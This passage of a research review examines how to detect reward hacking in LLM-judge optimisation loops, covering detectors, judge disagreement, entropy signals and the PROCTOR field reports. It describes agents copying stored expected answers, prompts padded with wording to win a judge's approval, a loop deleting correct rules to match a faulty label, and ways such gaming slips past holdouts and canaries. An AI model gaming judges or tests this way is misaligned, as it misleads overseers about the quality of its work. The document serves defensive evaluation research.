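The test is more useful on a batch of outputs. Suppose an operator runs it on 50 stored answers and investigates if it flags seven or more. With the error rates above, this would give a false alarm for about 5% of honest batches and catch about 81% of batches from a system where 17% of answers are gamed. That is good performance for 50 evaluations without trusted labels, but the calculation assumes that the error rates are the same on the operator's tasks and that errors on different answers are independent.

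### Cost and blind spots

According to Akter and colleagues, the test takes about 0.8 seconds per output and adds 2.1% to training time. People spend about 25 minutes on spot checks in a run with ten checkpoints. The percentage is low partly because training itself takes a long time. Someone who only runs an agent would need 11 judgements per answer instead of one, plus ten rewrites and their audits. For 50 answers and a panel of three judges, that comes to 1,650 judgements.

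The researchers also tested gaming that does not depend on layout, using 150 examples each of confidently invented facts, flattery and made-up citations. The stress test caught only 12% to 18% of them, because an invented fact that raises the judge's score in a bullet point will usually raise it in a paragraph too. Correlation tracking caught 67% to 71%, so detecting this kind of gaming depended largely on having human scores.

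The system's results held up fairly well in new conditions. F1 fell from 0.734 to 0.709 on types of layout change that the researchers had not used in development. With the thresholds unchanged, F1 was 0.741 for Mistral-7B and 0.727 for Qwen-2-7B, close to the 0.732 for Llama-3-8B. Training models with a description of the detector and instructions to evade it hurt performance more, lowering precision to 65.9% and raising the false-alarm rate from 5.1% to 12.3%.

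This fits a more general finding in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its success during training. An operator who puts a stress test inside an optimisation loop therefore shouldn't rely on the error rates from Akter and colleagues' main experiment.

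The published paper also differs a good deal from an earlier preprint by the same three researchers, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025). The preprint studied reinforcement-learning agents in games, simulated robots and other test environments, using six detectors for different kinds of gaming, and reported a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%. The published version adds the experiments with language-model judges. Its abstract attributes the same two figures to the stress test, but its appendix still lists them as results of the six detectors, so they are not evidence about rewriting outputs for a judge.

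### Disagreement between judges as a detector

An *ensemble* of reward models gives several scores to the same output. The training process can treat disagreement between them as a sign that the score is unreliable, but this can't catch an error that all the models make. Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles in 2023. According to *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), they found that ensembles reduce gaming but don't eliminate it. In that paper's own experiments, models learned to produce convincing wrong answers, and the judges' errors also appeared in judges from other model families.

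Akter and colleagues' paper comes closest to testing Bhardwaj's entropy signal directly, because it compares its full system with disagreement between judges. Disagreement caught 66% of gamed outputs, and its precision implies a false-alarm rate of about 6.7%. Disagreement therefore contains information about gaming, though less than the full system uses.

The design of that experiment made disagreement between judges more likely. The researchers trained each model against one fixed judge, so a second judge that had played no part in training was more likely to recognise gamed outputs. In Qualixar OS, the loop optimises for the whole panel's scores, and nothing in it favours outputs that divide the judges. The useful warning sign in the experiment was presumably high disagreement, whereas Bhardwaj's rule responds to low entropy.

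A stronger judge added to a panel may make the same kinds of mistakes as the weaker ones. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36%, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the one required. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. The two judges may still have made mistakes on different answers, which would leave some disagreement to detect.

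### Signals from the agent's own probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Mahmoud and colleagues used these probabilities to build a detector that does not ask a judge for anything. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt and sampled ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then compared how probable the model found those answers with the rubric and without it:

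Δ = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it),

where each log-probability is an average per token. The result, which they call the *self-internalization gap*, is normally negative. It approaches zero as the model comes to answer in the same way whether or not it can see the rubric.

In all four main runs, this measure had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the reference panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. With the weak judge, the measure stopped rising partway through training while the judge's own score kept rising, so the researchers could have used it to decide when to stop. Four runs with one base model are not much evidence, and nobody has tested the measure on a loop that only rewrites prompts. It also requires token probabilities, which some model providers don't offer.

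*Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) estimates quality from the same kind of data. It calculates the entropy of the model's choice at each token, using only the 20 most probable tokens. A simple classifier then learns to predict quality from summaries of these values, such as their average and maximum. This entropy measures how uncertain the agent's model was while writing, whereas verdict entropy is calculated from judges' verdicts.

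The results varied widely by model. The researchers trained the classifier on two sets of science and maths questions and used it to estimate accuracy on eight others. The average error was 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini and 15 for GPT-OSS-20B. They also tried to predict the scores that GPT-5.4-mini, as a judge, gave to real chatbot conversations in 11 categories. For four of nine models, predicted and actual category scores correlated at 0.79 to 0.91. For the other five, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.54 and could be due to chance.

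*Entropy Sentinel* did not test gaming. Nobody in the experiment was optimising the answers, and the chatbot part defined quality by the judge's score. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro point out that a classifier trained on a biased judge inherits the bias. They also warn that new instructions or formatting can shift token entropy even when the model's ability hasn't changed. An optimisation loop constantly changes instructions and formatting, so even harmless changes could trigger false alarms.

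### The missing test at 50 evaluations

None of these experiments tested whether verdict entropy or the calibration gap can detect gaming with around 50 evaluations. Akter and colleagues came closest, but they classified single outputs rather than a window of them, and their judges gave scores without stating their confidence.

A direct test is feasible with existing tools. It could use maths problems such as those in GSM8K, whose known answers provide free trusted labels. Three judges from different developers would give a verdict and a confidence without seeing the answers. A loop would rewrite the agent's prompt, and the researchers would compare four conditions:

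| Condition | What changes | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The original prompt stays in use | No warning |
| Real improvement | The loop selects prompts by the known answers | No warning |
| One biased judge | One judge gives extra credit for a chosen feature, as in CHERRL | Warning |
| Three biased judges | All the judges give that credit | Warning |

The most important comparison is between a case where the agent really improves and a case where three judges are biased, with approval rising by the same amount in both. If it rises from 80% to 95%, the earlier calculations predict that entropy pooled over 50 verdicts will trigger a warning about 90% of the time in each case. The calibration gap should distinguish the cases better if the judges' confidence rises when they are fooled, and the experiment would also show whether it does.

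A fifth condition would let the loop exploit whatever natural weaknesses it finds, to check that the planted biases are realistic. Gaming would have no exact starting point in this condition, but researchers could still use the known answers to detect when scores and accuracy diverged.

The researchers could save 500 outputs from each run and draw thousands of random windows of 20, 50, 100 or 200 outputs to measure false alarms and power without more runs. They could measure detection delay by joining honest outputs to gamed ones. But windows from one run all contain the same kind of gaming, so the number of separate runs matters more than the number of windows. If a detector worked in 10 of 20 runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If it worked in 50 of 100 runs, the range would be about 40% to 60%. Twenty runs in each of the four main conditions would require 40,000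 outputs and 120,000 verdicts.

Each detector should run twice, once with its published threshold and once with a threshold that gives every detector the same false-alarm rate. Without the second run, a detector could look more sensitive only because it warns more often. Researchers could also compute the calibration signal using only one in five labels, which would show how well it works when lawyers or other experts can check only a fraction of the outputs.

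## Field reports from working agent systems

The most detailed account of gaming in a production system comes from PROCTOR, the loop that Wahi ran for months to improve contract-review agents and a judge of code quality. A coordinating agent runs the tests and is the only component that can change files. One language model diagnoses the failed cases, another drafts a small edit to the prompt, and a third, called the Teacher, grades the edit. None of these three has access to tools or the held-out test cases.

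Seven of the ten test suites have fewer than 20 cases. Wahi counts eleven kinds of failure, although his catalogue lists twelve: four biases in judges, three faults in scoring software, two errors in reference labels and three forms of gaming. Some of these failures had little to do with the judge. In one, a software bug labelled a contract without its required tax clauses as compliant, and the loop then deleted correct tax rules from the agent's prompt so that the agent's answers would match the label.

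Wahi did not compute verdict entropy or a calibration gap for any of these failures, so the assessments of those signals below are calculated from his published figures.

### Wording that the judge rewarded

The vocabulary trick in contract review raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% without improving defect detection. Wahi doesn't describe how he discovered it. The suites that score explanations also score whether the agent classified each clause correctly, so comparing the two scores would have revealed it.

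The jump is based on very few cases, since these suites have at most 19 each. If both figures come from one suite, 23.1% must be 3 of 13 and 80.0% must be 4 of 5, 8 of 10 or 12 of 15. The two runs therefore scored different numbers of explanations, and Wahi doesn't explain why.

An entropy signal would have missed the change. There was only one judge, so disagreement between judges could not be measured. The entropy of its pooled verdicts would have been 0.54 nats before and 0.50 after, because a set of mostly failures is about as mixed as a set of mostly passes.

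A calibration signal would have required a lawyer to read the explanations. The judge returned only pass or fail, so the closest equivalent is its pass rate minus the share of explanations the lawyer accepts. If 23% of the explanations were sound before and after the gaming, this gap rose from 0 to 0.57, and ten labelled explanations would have been enough to show it. But Wahi also reports that the judge failed a sound explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. If 80% had been sound all along, the gap would have gone from −0.57 to 0, and the judge would have looked better calibrated after the gaming.

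### Agents that read stored answers

In early test runs, agents could open files from previous evaluations that contained the expected answers, and some copied the answers. The agent passed all 47 cases in a commercial contract suite. After Wahi removed the files and the agent's file tools, it passed 32, or 68.1%. Across six suites, every run with access to the answers scored 100%, while runs without access scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

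Those differences may slightly overstate the cheating, because the clean runs also removed tools that the agents had used legitimately. In one tool-free baseline, four cases timed out because the prompt still included an instruction to open a reference file.

A badly written test case showed that agents with access to the answers were copying them. These agents passed the test, which required them to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, something no agent would do through honest analysis.

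Verdict entropy, which can be computed without labels, would have dropped from 0.63 to 0 on the 47 cases. But it would also be 0 for an agent that honestly passed every case. On the smallest suite, where the clean agent passed eight of nine cases, one more honest pass would have lowered the entropy from 0.35 to 0.

The calibration gap would not have revealed the copying, because it is calculated from the same labels the agents copied. Their answers matched every label, so measured accuracy was 100% and confidence could not exceed it. An operator would have needed new cases whose answers were not in the files. By the sample-size formula for a fixed window, about 17 such cases would have been enough to distinguish an accuracy of 68% from a reported 100%.

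### A judge that fitted its tuning set

Wahi also ran a loop that rewrote the instructions for a judge scoring code from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 directories, the judge gave the same score as the human experts on 80% of them, but on the full suite of 54 it matched the reference scores on only 51.9%.

These percentages are 12 of 15 and 28 of 54. If the 15 were part of the 54 and the judge scored them the same way again, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Chance alone would make the tuning set look that much better only about 1% of the time. But part of the drop may come from the labels, since a model produced them for 39 of the directories.

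Calibration drift, meaning a fall in the judge's agreement with trusted labels, would have shown the problem with about ten labelled directories from outside the tuning set. The entropy of the judge's scores would not have helped, because it doesn't depend on whether the scores are right.

Wahi reports six rounds of tuning on the full suite:

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error in points |
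|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar leak in interface code | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Rounds 2 to 5 changed what the instructions asked the judge to check and produced no overall gain. Round 6 changed only the order of the output, making the judge write its reasons before choosing a score. Wahi considers this his most effective change. It gained five directories over round 5 but only three over the original rubric. Every judge in his study came from one model family, so the result needs to be repeated with judges from other families.

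### A failure that entropy would have caught

In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the code judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote text that the scoring software couldn't read, and the software silently recorded a 3 for everything. Since 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's erratic scores, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop kept the broken prompt. A person found the fault during an audit.

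If every score is 3, the entropy of the scores is zero. A monitor could have caught this failure after a few directories and without labels, because working judges rarely give identical scores to very different programs. This is a good use for an entropy signal, although here it detects a broken judge rather than gaming.

### Acceptance rules that overrule a judge

Wahi concludes that a judge should advise and that deterministic rules should decide. PROCTOR applies four such rules to a proposed edit before the Teacher reads it:

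- The edit may add no more than one worked example.
- It may change no more than two instructions, or five if the diagnosis calls for a restructuring.
- It may not tell the agent to read files, search, run commands or call outside services.
- The edited prompt must still load correctly and ask for the same output format.

The Teacher cannot approve an edit that breaks any of these rules. If the edit passes both stages, the coordinating agent applies it, reruns the tests and reverses it if the pass rate on the training cases fell. The first four checks need no evaluations, so they work equally well on a system that is rarely used.

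In about fifty iterations, PROCTOR logged 13 rejections or reversals. Six edits lowered the pass rate after the Teacher had approved them, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three others added instructions for the agent to use tools, and two added too many examples. The remaining two entries are the placeholder rubric and the impossible case that agents passed by reading stored answers.

The log makes the rules look somewhat more effective than they were. It includes the placeholder rubric, although Wahi writes elsewhere that the automatic gate promoted that prompt and only a human audit caught it. The two edits with too many examples broke a limit that the optimiser had not been given, since its instructions allowed three.

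None of the 13 entries covers wording designed to win a judge's approval, and the rules would probably allow such an edit. For example, an instruction to begin each explanation with certain legal terms is short, needs no tools and leaves the output format unchanged. It also raises the pass rate, so the loop would keep it. Only the Teacher, itself a language-model judge, could reject it. The Teacher may allow an edit up to three attempts, with feedback each time, so the optimiser can also learn what the Teacher accepts.

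### Holdouts of four to eight cases

A *frozen holdout* is a set of test cases that the operator sets aside before optimisation starts. PROCTOR's optimiser never sees these cases, and the coordinating agent reads only their overall pass rate. If the training score rises but the held-out score doesn't, the system warns that the prompt may be overfitting, meaning it has adapted to the training cases rather than the task.

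Most of Wahi's holdouts have four to eight cases, so a single case moves the result by 12 to 25 percentage points. If an edit fixes 10% of all cases and breaks none, a holdout of eight would still show no improvement 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and a holdout of four 66% of the time, so the warning would often be false. PROCTOR skips the holdout for suites with fewer than 20 cases.

Wahi claims real generalisation only for his largest suite, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. He considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence, but the held-out gain is only two cases. One case more or fewer would have made it 15.8 or 5.3 points.

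Even a large holdout can't detect wording that inflates the judge's scores if the same judge scores the holdout. The holdout scores would rise too, which would look like evidence that the improvement was real.

### Canary cases

After the impossible case exposed the copying, Wahi began adding impossible cases on purpose as canaries. No honest agent can pass them, so a perfect score on the suite triggers an audit before anyone accepts the result.

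A canary works without a baseline, a window or any knowledge of how the agent got the answer. One canary can be enough if the agent copies every answer, as Wahi's agents apparently did. If an agent copied only 20% of the answers, chosen at random, one canary would catch it 20% of the time and five would catch it 67% of the time.

An agent that writes prose to please the judge doesn't trigger a canary, because it has no access to the expected answer and fails the case as an honest agent would. Wahi adds that an agent that cheats selectively could fail the canary on purpose, though he has not observed this. A canary can also raise a false alarm when a language model decides whether the agent passed, because the model may accept a wrong answer.

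*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) proposes a variant that avoids this problem. The operator hides long random values in parts of the test environment that an honest agent has no reason to open. A simple text search will find any that appear in the agent's output, and an agent is very unlikely to produce one by chance. The search would miss an agent that reads the answers without repeating a hidden value.

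### Scoring an agent that does nothing

Some metrics can be gamed before any optimisation begins. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that translates database programs from Oracle to PostgreSQL. At one point, an empty translation scored higher than the agent on every headline metric the team had published.

One of those metrics compared the outputs of the original and translated programs and gave full marks when both printed nothing. Eleven of the first 20 original programs printed nothing, so an empty translation of any of them would get full marks. Another metric counted programs that PostgreSQL accepted, but PostgreSQL accepts some code without checking whether the things the code refers to exist. About 78% of the acceptances were uninformative for this reason.

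Grynets and colleagues now score an agent that does nothing before they trust a metric. If that agent scores as well as a real one, they don't let any optimisation loop use the metric. The check requires one run of the do-nothing agent, which costs almost nothing, on cases the team already has.

For the contract agent, the equivalent is a program that answers "complies" to every clause. If 80% of clauses comply, this program has an accuracy of 0.80, the same as the agent. An operator who tracked only accuracy could therefore miss a loop turning a useful agent into one that never finds a breach.

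An agent that does nothing won't reveal whether a judge rewards padding, because it writes none. An operator could extend the test by submitting the same paragraph of legal boilerplate for every clause and counting how many explanations the judge passes. Wahi's explanation judge might well have failed this test, which would have taken fewer than 20 evaluations.

### How often a judge changes its verdict

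In *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks*, Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how much verdicts vary when the agents' work stays the same. They recorded two business-data agents at Amazon working on 20 cases each. Three judge models then scored the same recordings five times using two evaluation tools, and a third tool scored them with fixed text-matching rules. The resulting 5,605 evaluations came from only 40 cases, so the study gives much better evidence about the judges than about the agents.

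| What the tool examines | All five verdicts the same |
|---|---|
| Text matching only | 100% of cases |
| A judge reading the agent's answer | 92% |
| A judge reading the full record of the agent's work | 82% |

The results behind the averages vary widely. In one set-up, Qwen3 32B was consistent on only 20% of cases when judging the style of answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could see the full record, it never changed its verdict on whether answers were faithful to the data. The researchers conclude that the judges are not reliable enough to approve or block software releases automatically, but are useful for finding patterns across many cases.

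If all five verdicts agree on 82% of cases, two single verdicts would disagree on roughly 7% to 10%, depending on how the variation is spread. Scoring the same 50 answers twice with the same judge would typically change the number of approvals by about two. A single approval can decide whether the pooled entropy rule gives a warning, so a second run could easily create or remove a warning. Grynets and colleagues found that one of their judges was even noisier. It changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even though they had set its randomness to zero.

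Noise also makes judges on a panel disagree. If each of three judges has a 4% chance of giving an unusual verdict, about 11% of the answers they would otherwise agree on will show a split. An operator who treats disagreement as a warning sign should first measure how often noise causes it on frozen answers.

Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, however. In a later phase with 72 cases, the perfectly consistent text-matching tool marked every case as a failure. The judge with the full record was the least consistent but performed best, catching 30 of 33 failures with four false alarms. The judge that saw only the answer caught 29 but raised 19 false alarms.

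The trusted labels contained errors too. After the automated judges flagged some answers, the human expert changed nine of the 72 labels from pass to fail. If lawyers missed mistakes in the contract agent's work at that rate, measured accuracy would be 0.125 too high and the calibration gap 0.125 too small. The persuasive style's gap of 0.16 would then shrink to 0.035, below the detector's limit of 0.15.

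### Systems with much more traffic

Heavier use makes it easier to collect labels, but operators still have to account for dependence between exchanges. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, analysed 8,537 exchanges between a business-analysis agent and 1,136 users. They randomly split the users into two groups 4,000 times and compared the groups on seven metrics. Both groups used the same agent, so any difference flagged between them was a false alarm. A test that treated each exchange as independent gave at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits.

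After Ren and Ahn grouped the data by user and adjusted the thresholds, the rate fell to 4.5%. The corrected test could still detect only fairly large changes. The agent normally failed to deliver an answer in 3.6% of exchanges, and this had to rise by 3.2 percentage points before the test caught it 80% of the time. For users repeating a request, the rise had to be 18.1 points. They found these limits by inserting artificial faults into logged conversations, a method that would also suit Bhardwaj's detector.

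They also check whether a metric improves when the agent's work gets worse. The share of users who returned within seven days was higher after a failure (79.1%) than otherwise (60.4%), apparently because many came back to repeat the failed request. A loop that maximised this metric could have learned to leave work unfinished. When the researchers excluded repeated requests, the share was 47.5% after a failure and 55.7% otherwise.

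Another of their audits found that the judges had seen only about 6% of the text of long reports. When the judges read 20 reports in full, the average quality score fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and only one report was free of contradictions. Nobody had optimised the agent against these scores, but an optimisation loop could have ignored most of the text.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Netflix that resembles an optimisation loop. A model writes short explanations of why a viewer might like a title, and judges pass or reject them. The model revises a rejected explanation up to three times using the judge's reason, and the system discards it if it still fails. The pass rate rises with each revision, which may reflect better explanations, explanations better fitted to the judge, or both.

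To monitor the judges, people rate about 300 explanations a week out of hundreds of thousands. If a judge normally agrees with people 90% of the time, one week of ratings is enough to reliably detect a change of about five percentage points. Netflix also ran a five-week experiment with tens of millions of members, in which the explanations led members to watch more unfamiliar titles. That result is useful evidence independent of the judges' scores, but an office that reviews five clauses a week has no comparable source.

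Smaller operators can still copy the way some companies collect labels. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a person labels each sampled conversation without seeing the judge's verdict. If the two disagree, a more senior reviewer reads both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides. This should catch many human errors like those in the Amazon study, as well as gamed answers that fool only the judge. It misses cases where the person and the judge make the same mistake.

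### Gaming that nobody noticed

Field reports cannot show how often gaming occurs. Wahi recorded the failures he came across while doing other work, and he warns against inferring their relative frequency from his list. He doesn't report how many runs had access to stored answers or how many of his accepted edits later proved to be gaming. His follow-up paper describes the vocabulary case as evidence of exploitation rather than a controlled measurement of how scores and quality diverge.

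The cases Wahi found were also the easier ones to find. The copying was discovered because someone had made a mistake in a test case. The vocabulary trick was visible because a separate score in the same suite, based on human labels, didn't change. Wahi's two suites of free-form contract work (147 cases in total) have no such score because a judge alone decides whether each answer is correct. If an optimiser had found a similar trick there, the only visible result would have been a higher pass rate.

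Estimating how often gaming occurs would require comparing a random sample of accepted prompt changes with the versions they replaced, using labels held out from the loop. Wahi's roughly fifty iterations would be too few, because even if all fifty changes were accepted and none involved gaming, the true rate could still be nearly 6%.
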